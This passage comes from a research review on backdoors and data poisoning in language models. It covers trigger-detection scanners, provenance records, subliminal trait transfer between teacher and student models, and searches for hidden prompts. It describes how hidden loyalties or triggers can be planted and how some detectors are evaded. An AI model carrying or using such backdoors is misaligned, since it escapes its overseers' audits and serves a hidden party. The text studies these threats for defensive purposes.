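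### Attackers who control only the data

In all of these proofs, the attacker controls the training process or the weights. They therefore apply to a developer who builds a hidden loyalty into its own model, or to someone who uploads an altered version of a public one, but not to a stranger who can only publish poisoned web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods pick up its traces.

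Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since given a more general reason to think that poisoners can't achieve cryptographic secrecy. He considers an attacker who has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers and conveys it to the model only by labeling each training example as a trigger or not. The backdoor works on new inputs only if the model learns the rule from those examples. But if the attacker's training run can learn the rule, a defender's can too.

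In symbols, let *S* be the attacker's labelled examples, Train(*S*) the model that results from training on them, and *B* a check of whether the backdoor fires on an input *x*. Then

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is itself a classifier for triggers. If the backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and stays quiet on 95% of other inputs, *h* is right 95% of the time. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the procedure and expect to do equally well. A rule that is too hard to learn would keep the defender out, but then poisoning couldn't install it in the first place.

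Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and only the attacker knew the rule. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models worked it out with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their training lists, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Kaneko also tested three attacks from earlier research, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy on these was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

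This result helps defenders, but it doesn't guarantee that they can find every poisoned backdoor. The defender in the theorem starts with labelled examples of triggers, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor fire has none. Kaneko tried to make up for the missing examples by running an existing trigger-recovery tool on the backdoored model. When a trigger required one particular string, or two together, the results were as good as with true labels. When it required three to eight, the defender generally needed more examples, and with ten the method mostly failed. The tool also used the backdoor's exact response as its target, which an auditor usually won't have.

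The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to the secret, or who tamper with the weights or the random numbers. The German-speaking backdoor from the number-list experiments may be another exception, because its training data contained no German and a defender would have had no examples of the unwanted behaviour to label. Kaneko has removed the cryptographic barrier for the most familiar kind of poisoning, but finding the first trigger is still difficult in practice.

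### Detectors that look for the trigger

Several research groups have tried to find triggers without any examples. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a Microsoft scanner that searches a model for memorised pieces of its poisoned training data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of backdoored models and compared several search methods on it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger in the difference between two sets of weights, without running the suspect model.

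| Detector | What the defender needs | Backdoored models | Triggers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The model's files | 47, with 270 million to 14 billion weights | A working trigger in 36 of 41 models with a fixed response and 5 of 6 that write insecure code | None in 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues' look-up | The model, the behaviour to look for and a list of candidate triggers | About 800, with 1 to 70 billion weights | The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17 | No single rate; in the worst case, 97% of random candidates also produced the behaviour |
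| Khilar's weight comparison | The suspect weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 with ordinary backdoors, on two models with under 400 million weights | Part of the trigger in all 14 | None in 6 clean models, in a version that corrects for differences in training |

The Microsoft scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise unusual training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. Depending on the model and the task, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average. The scanner then collects recurring strings and tests whether any of them changes the model's attention and answers as a trigger would.

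Triggers are often imprecise, so a defender may need only part of the phrase. In the smallest model, a single token (a word or fragment of a word) from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In three of the five fixed-response models that the scanner missed, its best candidate was a piece of the backdoor's own hostile response, which might well have made a person reading the output suspicious.

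The scanner may perform worse in practice, for several reasons. Half of the examples used to fine-tune the test models were poisoned, whereas the pretraining attack described earlier poisoned only 0.1% of the text. A model trained on less poison may memorise less of it. The scanner can search for candidates without advance knowledge of the bad behaviour, but its final step used one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so a different kind of behaviour would need a new score. The scanner raised no false alarms on clean models, but only 13 were tested, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 90 false alarms among the 9,000 or so Hugging Face models altered to stop refusing requests.

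Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed phrases, and they warn that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Its test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about fictional franchises such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have set it off. This tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the full scanner, but it suggests that a model may not leak a trigger that consists of a topic and a tone.

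Hughes and colleagues instead consider a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. It worked much better to try about 24,000 candidate strings on about 150 prompts each and rank them by how often they produced the bad behaviour.

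The list of candidates in that experiment always included the planted trigger, so the result shows only that a defender can often recognise a trigger when they try it, which is much easier than thinking of it. A defender could list all single tokens but not all possible phrases. However, some of the backdoors had hardly worked to begin with, so the 14 cases where the trigger didn't come first aren't all failures of the method.

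Jailbreaks were also the main source of false alarms. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, almost any added string changed the answer, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most such strings, while keeping nearly all of the real triggers, by measuring how strongly each string weakened the link between the model's weights and the behaviour in question. This filter requires the weights, but the look-up uses only outputs, so a customer with an ordinary interface could run it, given permission and the money for about 3.6 million queries per model.

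The look-up also works poorly when the trigger is an idea rather than particular wording. One model, trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so the defender could identify the general category but not the planted phrases. Another kind of backdoor made a model hostile whenever the conversation turned to a particular person, whatever the wording. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognising its situation, but they didn't test any. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues report trying to recover triggers of the form "the year is 2028" from models' internals when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A defender who can't find the trigger might still notice when the backdoor fires, which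 *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats as a different problem.

Khilar's method is the clearest demonstration of what a second set of weights can add. It measures how strongly the change in weights acts on each token and compares the result with clean fine-tuning. The comparison is essential because tokens rank in much the same order even for two unrelated clean versions of the same model. But the test models were tiny, and Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from perfect to 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) as models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Khilar also found that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

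The theorems and the detectors hardly contradict each other, because they deal with different attackers. The theorems describe attackers who hide perfectly in networks unlike today's language models. The detectors have succeeded mostly against attackers who used a fixed phrase and weren't trying to evade that detector. The attackers who matter most probably fall in between. They can read the published detectors and may control much of the training, but they are working on a real language model. No one has yet proved that these attackers will succeed or shown that any detector reliably stops them.

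### Provenance and secure training

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes shifting much of the work to an earlier stage. It mainly addresses the risk that, once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, somebody could give an AI a secret loyalty and use it to seize power. The loyalty might be active all the time, or it might only be activated by a password. The attacker could be a foreign government, an employee or a misaligned AI system.

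The note sets out three levels of protection. Under Plan A, the developer audits each trained model with both black-box and white-box methods, prevents anyone from swapping it for another model afterwards, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Plan B leaves out the data tracking. Plan C is audits alone, and the note's author suspects that leading companies are at this level now. He expects Plan B to prove insufficient in the end and suggests using it only while companies build what Plan A requires.

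Forethought argues, without relying on cryptography, that an attacker who can insert unrecorded data and practise against the developer's audits has a large advantage even if their backdoor is detectable in principle. Tracking training data makes it harder to insert data unnoticed, and lets the developer filter the data before training and search it again if an audit turns up something odd. The note recommends extra caution with data generated partway through training, since an attacker with access to the half-trained model could have tailored the data to it.

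In January 2026, the note's author thought that black-box audits could probably still catch a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* later reported failed audits, which make tracking more urgent than the note suggested.

But a record of where a document came from doesn't establish that the document is harmless. If a stranger poisons a web page and a developer collects it, the record will be accurate and nobody will have any reason to examine the page. Such a record is much more useful for data that another model wrote, because the developer can investigate that model for unwanted traits.

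Tracking the data would also fail to stop the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the attacker trains on exactly the right data. To rule it out, a customer would need proof that the training ran as agreed and that the random numbers were fair. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, in which case one honest server would be enough to make them fair. Existing methods for proving that a computation ran correctly take considerably more computation than the original. They are also less useful to a customer who is paying for the provider's expertise than to one who is only renting computers, because a customer who can't specify the training has nothing to check it against.

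A developer that fears outsiders or a rogue employee can keep the training records itself. If the developer is the suspect, an outside auditor has to confirm that the records are complete and that the recorded training produced the model now in use, which requires even more access than inspecting the weights. People who download a model from a public site usually get no such records, so inspection may be their only option.

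The case for provenance is strongest as an addition to inspection. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor, but the detectors can catch careless attackers, so a developer that stopped inspecting would make those attackers' work easier. A good provenance record would also make inspection more effective by giving auditors the earlier weights and the data to compare.

### Where the three views part

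People who want auditors to have the weights, people who prefer an interface, and people who would rely on provenance agree on more than one would expect from their arguments. Most of their remaining disagreement is about four questions that evidence could help answer.

- Do attackers need the weights? If they do, keeping weights closed prevents attacks, as Shevlane's argument would suggest. If publishing poisoned text is enough, closed weights mainly get in the way of outside researchers.
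- Can anyone screen training data for hidden traits and triggers? Plan A is much stronger if the answer is yes. If it is no, records of the data are useful mostly for tracing an attack after somebody has discovered it by other means.
- Do a model's internals reveal more than queries do? Casper and colleagues' case depends on this, and Cen and Alur would want to see it shown for each kind of test. The cryptographers' answer is that for some backdoors neither will work.
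- What do fine-tuning APIs change? The experiments they make possible strengthen the case for an interface, but customers can also use them to supply a covert training attack.

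## Does an attacker need the weights?

Attackers often don't need the weights of the model they are targeting. The researchers who tampered with 0.1% of several models' pretraining text were imitating an attacker with no access to those models. Subliminal learning is a less obvious case, because the attacker's data has to change the student in a way that readers can't see. The mathematics suggests that this mostly takes a teacher with the same starting point as the student, not detailed knowledge of the student's internals.

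### The shared-initialisation theorem

Suppose a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights. Training changes the teacher slightly, and the student then takes one small training step toward matching the teacher's outputs. Cloud and colleagues proved that, to first order (ignoring effects that shrink faster than the step itself), this step cannot move the student away from the teacher. The theorem holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers and sentences about owls.

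Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in one line. Write Δ for the change in the teacher's weights, and *J* for the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and the student's step is proportional to

*J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether it points toward the teacher. The result is |*J*Δ|², which is a square and so can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change makes no difference, to first order, to the outputs that the student is copying.

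A model with two weights shows how this works. Its output is the sum of each weight times its corresponding input. Teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and training changes the teacher's by (1, 2). The student then trains on a single input, (1, −1), for which the teacher's output is 1 − 2 = −1 and the student's is 0. Training lowers the student's output by changing its weights in proportion to −1 × (1, −1) = (−1, 1). The dot product of this change and the teacher's is (−1 × 1) + (1 × 2) = +1, which is positive, so the student has moved toward the teacher. If the step is a tenth of that size, the squared distance between their weights falls from 5 to 4.82.

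However, the student's first weight has moved the wrong way. On the input (1, 0), the teacher's output rose from 0 to 1, while the student's fell from 0 to −0.1. If that output expressed the trait the attacker cared about, the student would have become slightly less like the teacher in that respect. The theorem guarantees that the student moves toward the teacher overall, but not on every output.

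The guarantee also depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Suppose the student had started at (0, 3). Its output on (1, −1) would be −3, below the teacher's −1, so it would change its weights in proportion to (2, −2). The dot product of this with the teacher's change is 2 − 4 = −2. This student gets better at copying the teacher's output while moving against the change that gave the teacher its trait. With other starting points, the dot product could be positive or negative.

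### From one step to thousands

Zhang and Chen stress that the theorem covers only the first step of training, and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested later steps on a small image classifier, using an experiment that Cloud and colleagues devised. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights, but saw only random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits. Over 100 runs, students recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

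At each step, Kitkana and Arora measured whether the student's update also pointed toward better digit recognition. It did on 78% of steps, but the average alignment was only 0.0075, where 1 is perfect. When they removed the aligned part of every update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students copied the three outputs as well as before. This slight but consistent alignment therefore caused nearly all of the effect. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion mathematically in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Over many steps, the strict guarantee breaks down because the weights drift and the teacher's other training examples interfere, but part of the update still points in the right direction.

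A shared starting point isn't always enough for transfer. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened once training had moved the teacher too far from that point. They also gave a teacher a hidden fault in recognising clothes and let the student copy only its answers about digits. Small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on essentially none of the fault, while a simpler network passed on about 41% of it. *J*Δ is small in the cases where transfer is weak, because the teacher's change hardly shows in the outputs that the student sees. All of these networks were tiny compared with a language model, so the results support the theorem's explanation but don't show how strong the effect should be in a chatbot.

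### Using the right model can matter more than reading it

An attacker can meet the theorem's condition without seeing the weights. An attacker who collects a model's answers through an API is using the same weights as anyone who later fine-tunes that model, even though the provider never reveals them. Downloading a different model would let the attacker read all its weights, but wouldn't guarantee that its outputs will affect the intended student.

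Cloud and colleagues' results mostly fit this. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the trait to students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to students based on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The one exception among the models they compared was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed traits to each other. They think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Outsiders usually can't look up whether closed models are related in this way.

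The attacker also needs somebody to train a suitable student on the data, and publishing the weights matters more for this step. Anyone can fine-tune a published model, and everyone starts from the same weights, so one dataset could affect many unrelated projects. If the weights stay closed, the likely students are the developer's own later models and the models customers train through a fine-tuning API. Closed weights therefore reduce the number of exposed students, but they don't prevent an attacker from producing the data. A developer who trains a new model from fresh random weights gets some protection, even if the training data includes text from an older model.

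### Transfer between unrelated models

That protection is incomplete. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and measured how likely each student was to name that animal. They counted a run as a clear success if the student was more likely to name the animal than any control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

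| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median gain among clear successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% of runs | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
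| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, far more often than chance would explain, so shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. But transfer was usually much weaker without them, and the medians in the table overstate it because they exclude failed runs. There were outliers, including one Pythia student that gained 61 points despite different starting weights and a different data order. An attacker couldn't count on such a result, because the person training the student chooses the settings. The strongest results between different Pythia models also tended to come after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability, though this wasn't a problem for OLMo.

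Tang and colleagues also trained the student on the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, a richer signal than the teacher's text. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. The signal included the teacher's probabilities for animal words, which explains some of this transfer. In a version that left those words out, almost none of the preference passed from the smallest Pythia model to one more than twice its size.

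Transfer could also be stronger in one direction than the other. In the probability experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but picked up little from any of them. How well a model passes on a preference and how easily it picks one up seem to be separate properties, which develop at different points in pretraining. A developer who tests a model only on data from copies of itself could therefore conclude that it is safe even though data from another model would affect it.

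The more worrying result for access policy is in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, February 2026). The paper used ordinary preference data, in which each example contains two answers and a mark showing which is better. Selected subsets of this data gave students a favourite animal, made them answer in a language that didn't appear in the data, or gave them the persona of an evil ruler. The same subset also worked on students from other model families. Finding it required only log-probabilities from one open model, with no gradients and no access to the student. That is the second-lowest rung on the ladder of access set out earlier.

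*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports a similar result with a teacher of only about one billion parameters. Training on the selected data made four unrelated students more sycophantic or more misaligned, including Llama and Qwen models several times larger than the teacher. Students trained on random subsets changed less.

The shared-initialisation theorem can't explain this. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of Aden-Ali's co-authors, give a different explanation, which assumes that different models represent text in roughly the same way. A single example may be only faintly associated with a behaviour, but these associations can add up over thousands of examples, and they add up in other models too if the associations there are similar. This is plausible for models that learned from much the same internet text, though it remains an assumption.

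Shah, Chooi and colleagues found in *Covert Influence Between Language Models* that the signals hardest for people to detect were also the hardest to carry across model families. If that holds generally, an attacker who can't use the student's base model has to accept either a weaker effect or data that a careful reader is more likely to question.

### What carries the trait, and which models it exposes

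Researchers have proposed several explanations of how numbers can carry a preference. These explanations imply different answers about which models are at risk.

Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal to "divergence tokens", the few points where a teacher that loves owls would choose differently from one that loves cats, though the two would write mostly the same numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team excluded those points from training. If this is right, the most exposed students are the same model as the teacher or a near relative, because a few unusual choices single out the trait only for a student whose own predictions closely match the teacher's. The explanation also fits a finding by Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*. Feng found that showing a student 25,800 different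 examples twice worked better than showing it the same 10,000 up to 40 times, as one would expect if each new example supplied a few more divergence tokens.

Tang and colleagues complicated this account. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. This removed any trace of the teacher's choices at particular points, yet Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect and OLMo students kept 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect. Different models probably carry the signal in different features of the numbers. In the simplest case, the teacher merely overuses certain numbers, and a student can learn that without being closely related to the teacher.

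*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Blank and colleagues, attributes transfer to the single direction in the activations mentioned earlier. The paper calls this direction a steering vector because adding it steers the model's behaviour. It argues that a prompt such as "you love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. This explanation predicts which traits can transfer as well as which models are exposed. In Qwen, steering failed completely for four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and preferences for those four did not transfer either.

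The steering account implies that unrelated models should be fairly safe, because each model represents a concept in its own way. To test this, Blank and colleagues checked whether steering a model toward a trait made it better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait. It reliably did when both were the same model, but steering an OLMo model made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Steering did help two versions of the same OLMo model predict each other's text, so close relatives would still be exposed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reaches a stricter conclusion by treating the teacher as a random network when it writes the data. Only a student with the same internal structure could then recover the trait from the numbers. Tang and colleagues' results count against this stricter conclusion, but not against the claim that relatives are more exposed.

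Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector doesn't explain everything. *Beyond Owls* compared a steering vector with a student that had subliminally learned to count. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training data, the student was right 11.1% of the time, while steering with the vector never produced a correct answer. Preferences may be simple enough for one vector to capture, but skills seem to need more.

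Nief and colleagues claim that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, the fine-tuning method described earlier. This leads to a different prediction, that exposure depends on how the student is trained. Customers and hobbyists who fine-tune with LoRA would be exposed, and developers who train all the weights would not. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning failed when all the weights were trained, and that it varied with LoRA's rank, which sets how many independent directions the added weights can use. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, and both faded at higher ranks.

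Feng's experiments are evidence against this. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng tuned it separately for each rank, models trained at low ranks learned the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks and training all the weights failed with that much data. With 250,000 examples, every rank succeeded, and training all the weights approached the same level as the data grew toward a million. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights, even with the simplest training method, which Blank and colleagues had thought wouldn't work.

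The LoRA claim holds only as a claim about how much of the attacker's data the attack needs. Someone who trains a small adapter on a few thousand examples from a stranger may be vulnerable, while a developer who trains all the weights would have to train on far more of the attacker's data to be vulnerable too. Large developers do train on that much model-written text, but most of it comes from their own models.

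These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Divergence tokens concern where the signal is in the data, steering vectors concern what the student learns from it, and the dispute about LoRA is over when that learning succeeds. All of them imply that a model's outputs pose the most risk to models descended from it. None was designed to explain Aden-Ali and colleagues' results, in which the data was ordinary text and the students were unrelated to the teacher.

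### What gradients add

Adversarial examples offer a historical parallel. These are inputs, often images, that somebody has altered very slightly to make a model give the wrong output. An attacker with the weights can calculate gradients to find an effective alteration quickly. Keeping the weights closed made this harder but didn't prevent it, because alterations designed for one model often work on another that does the same job. Attackers could therefore develop alterations on an open model and expect some of them to work on the closed one, though usually less often than on the open one.

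Covert training attacks seem to be following the same course. Aden-Ali and colleagues' open model served as a substitute for unseen student models. Some evidence also suggests that deeper access helps. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased teachers by training a steering vector, which requires access to the model's internals, instead of by writing a prompt. Transfer was stronger than in ordinary subliminal learning, but a topic that transferred strongly in one run could still transfer weakly or not at all in the next.

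The parallel with attacks on image classifiers is limited in a way that favours defenders. Someone attacking a classifier can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked and try again, but someone who supplies training data may wait months for the result. They also don't control what other data is used or how long training lasts. Attackers learn less from practising on a substitute model when they can't reproduce the training run.

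*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the owner of a dataset to prove that somebody trained a model on it. Earlier methods relied on getting the model to repeat passages from its training data, which providers try to prevent. Bouaziz and colleagues instead used gradients to write text that teaches a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears anywhere in the data. The owner can later test whether a suspect model gives that response to the prompt.

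They tried this on language models that they pretrained from scratch. The added text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models did as well as usual on standard benchmarks. The chance that a model that had never trained on the data would produce such a good match was below 1 in 10⁵⁵.

The same result is also worrying, because a secret response is a kind of backdoor, and searching the training data for it would find nothing. Log-probabilities from an unrelated model were enough to instil broad dispositions, such as a favourite animal or a persona, while *Winter Soldier* planted exact sequences chosen by the owner. Attackers who want that much precision would probably benefit more from computing gradients, though they may be able to compute them on an open model instead of the target.

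## Can trait-carrying data be found before training?

All of these attacks fail if the developer recognises the data and leaves it out of training. Reading the data, or having a language model read it, has mostly failed to detect subliminal learning. Checks that calculate how likely the data is under a particular model have done much better, but the successful ones need that model's weights.

### Why reading the data fails

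Cloud and colleagues tried three ways of finding the traits in their own datasets. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait as it can pick up a task from a few demonstrations. None of these methods worked reliably. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, by Hadley and Gultepe, putting examples in the prompt failed even with hundreds or thousands of them. The same model does acquire the trait when it trains on those examples.

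Cloud and colleagues concluded that the patterns carrying the trait are unrelated to its meaning. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights of two small open models and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, such as one between cats and the number nine, noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama. They caution that this doesn't prove that noise carries the trait in unaltered models. If it does, the data would contain no meaningful sign of the trait for a reader to find.

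Filters have the same problem, because they remove only what a person or model can recognise. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had teacher models with a favourite animal produce data for ten tasks, including news summaries and lists of colours, minerals and musical instruments. They filtered out references to the animal with fixed rules and then with GPT-4.1 as a judge. Preferences still transferred to students in all ten tasks, though not for every animal. News summaries from a whale-loving teacher made the student choose whales almost every time, while those from a giraffe-loving teacher had no effect. Both sets had passed the same filter, so passing it did little to predict how the data would affect a student.

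Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge on four datasets meant to create a bias, and neither flagged any of the datasets. Training on one of them made a model give Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, likewise found that filters that judged the text did not stop a trait from passing through ordinary-looking instruction data.

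### Why probabilities can reveal what readers miss

In September 2026, Nathan Hu, Sanmi Koyejo and Christopher Potts explained in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* why data that looks meaningless to a reader can still reveal the teacher's trait. Their argument covers the common case where the trait comes from a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to love cats.

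Call the hidden prompt *t*. Let *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to question *x* under some candidate prompt *s*. The loss on that answer is −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*), which is low when the model finds the answer likely. Averaged over the questions and the teacher's answers to them, the expected loss is

*L*(*s*) = E[−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)].

Adding and subtracting log *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*) inside the average splits it into two parts:

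*L*(*s*) = E[−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*)] + E[log (*p*(*y* | *x*, *t*) / *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*))].

The first part doesn't contain *s*, so it is the same for every candidate. It measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are even to somebody who knows the hidden prompt. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the questions. So

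*L*(*s*) = constant + KL(answers under *t* ‖ answers under *s*).

KL divergence is never negative, so no candidate can fit the data better, on average, than the prompt that generated it. The divergence is zero only when the two prompts give every answer the same probability. Hu and colleagues also show that, under mild technical conditions, no other prompt fits equally well.

A small example shows why a reader would miss this. Suppose there are three possible next tokens at some point in a list of numbers. The cat-loving teacher gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the same model with its default prompt gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is

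0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) ≈ 0.1116 − 0.0863 + 0 ≈ 0.025

nats per token, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. In ten tokens, the teacher would choose the first option about five times and the default model about four times, and nobody could tell that difference from chance. Over 1,000 tokens with the same gap, the total is about 25 nats, with a typical variation of about 7 in either direction. A gap of 25 nats means that the data is tens of billions of times more probable under the teacher's prompt than under the default one.

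A model's token probabilities depend on the preceding text, so the teacher may favour a token in one place and avoid it in the next. A reader who counts tokens and compares the totals with those from a clean model can therefore miss the bias. Someone who can run the model can calculate the right comparison at each point and add up the results.

The gap in real data can be larger than in this example. On Hu and colleagues' number lists, the average loss was 0.410 under the teacher's own prompt and 0.516 under the default prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, the model that wrote them. The proof does not strictly apply to these lists, because it assumes unlimited data and unfiltered answers sampled from the model's full distribution. Hu and colleagues filtered the answers for format and used sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens. They therefore treat the proof as a reason to look for the hidden prompt,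 but not as a guarantee of finding it.

Anyone who can get log-probabilities from the right model could test a dataset for a suspected trait, such as a love of cats, by comparing the data's loss under the prompt "You love cats" with its loss under the default prompt. But there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

### Searching for the hidden prompt

Hu and colleagues' search method, SALVE, has three steps.

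1. It learns a soft prompt. An ordinary prompt consists of tokens, and the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt skips the tokens and lets the numbers take any value. SALVE starts with 128 random lists of numbers in the place where the system prompt would go. It uses gradients to adjust them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible, without changing the model's weights.
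2. It asks the model to put the soft prompt into words. With the soft prompt still in place, SALVE tells the model to repeat its system prompt. This works surprisingly often, although no such text ever existed. But the model sometimes falls back on a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant".
3. It builds a better description sentence by sentence, using a beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising. SALVE keeps four partial descriptions and samples 16 possible next sentences for each. It then tries all 64 results as ordinary system prompts, measures the loss on 256 training examples and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds, it returns the description with the lowest loss.

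Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on each of four datasets, generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. A run took about an hour and a half on a single high-end graphics processor. They compared SALVE with LARGO, the earlier method it builds on, and with seven other prompt-search methods. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Prompt | Average loss on the data | Runs in which the prompt named the animal | How often a model given the prompt chose the animal |
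|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| Found by LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| Found by GBDA, which uses gradients to choose tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Found by OPRO, which uses no gradients | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

None of the seven other methods named the animal in any run. Beam search made little difference here, since a simpler version of SALVE that generated many complete descriptions and kept the best also succeeded in 18 runs. Beam search helped more on harder data.

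OPRO is the most relevant comparison for somebody without the weights, because it used the data and the losses but no gradients. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read examples from the dataset, proposed prompts, saw how well they scored, and proposed more, for 50 rounds. It couldn't find a pattern that wasn't visible in the data. Its prompts were sensible descriptions of the task, such as continuing a numeric puzzle, but they fitted the data worse than Qwen's default prompt did. It did recover a visible pattern in all five runs when Hu and colleagues gave it lists whose hidden instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7.

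The other six methods all used gradients, and they failed too. Several found strings that fitted the data better than the default prompt, but the strings were gibberish and revealed nothing about the trait. The versions that also tried to produce readable text fitted the data less well and still didn't name the animal. Gradients were necessary for success in this comparison, but not sufficient. SALVE and LARGO, the only methods that ever named an animal, used gradients and also had the model itself translate what the gradients had found.

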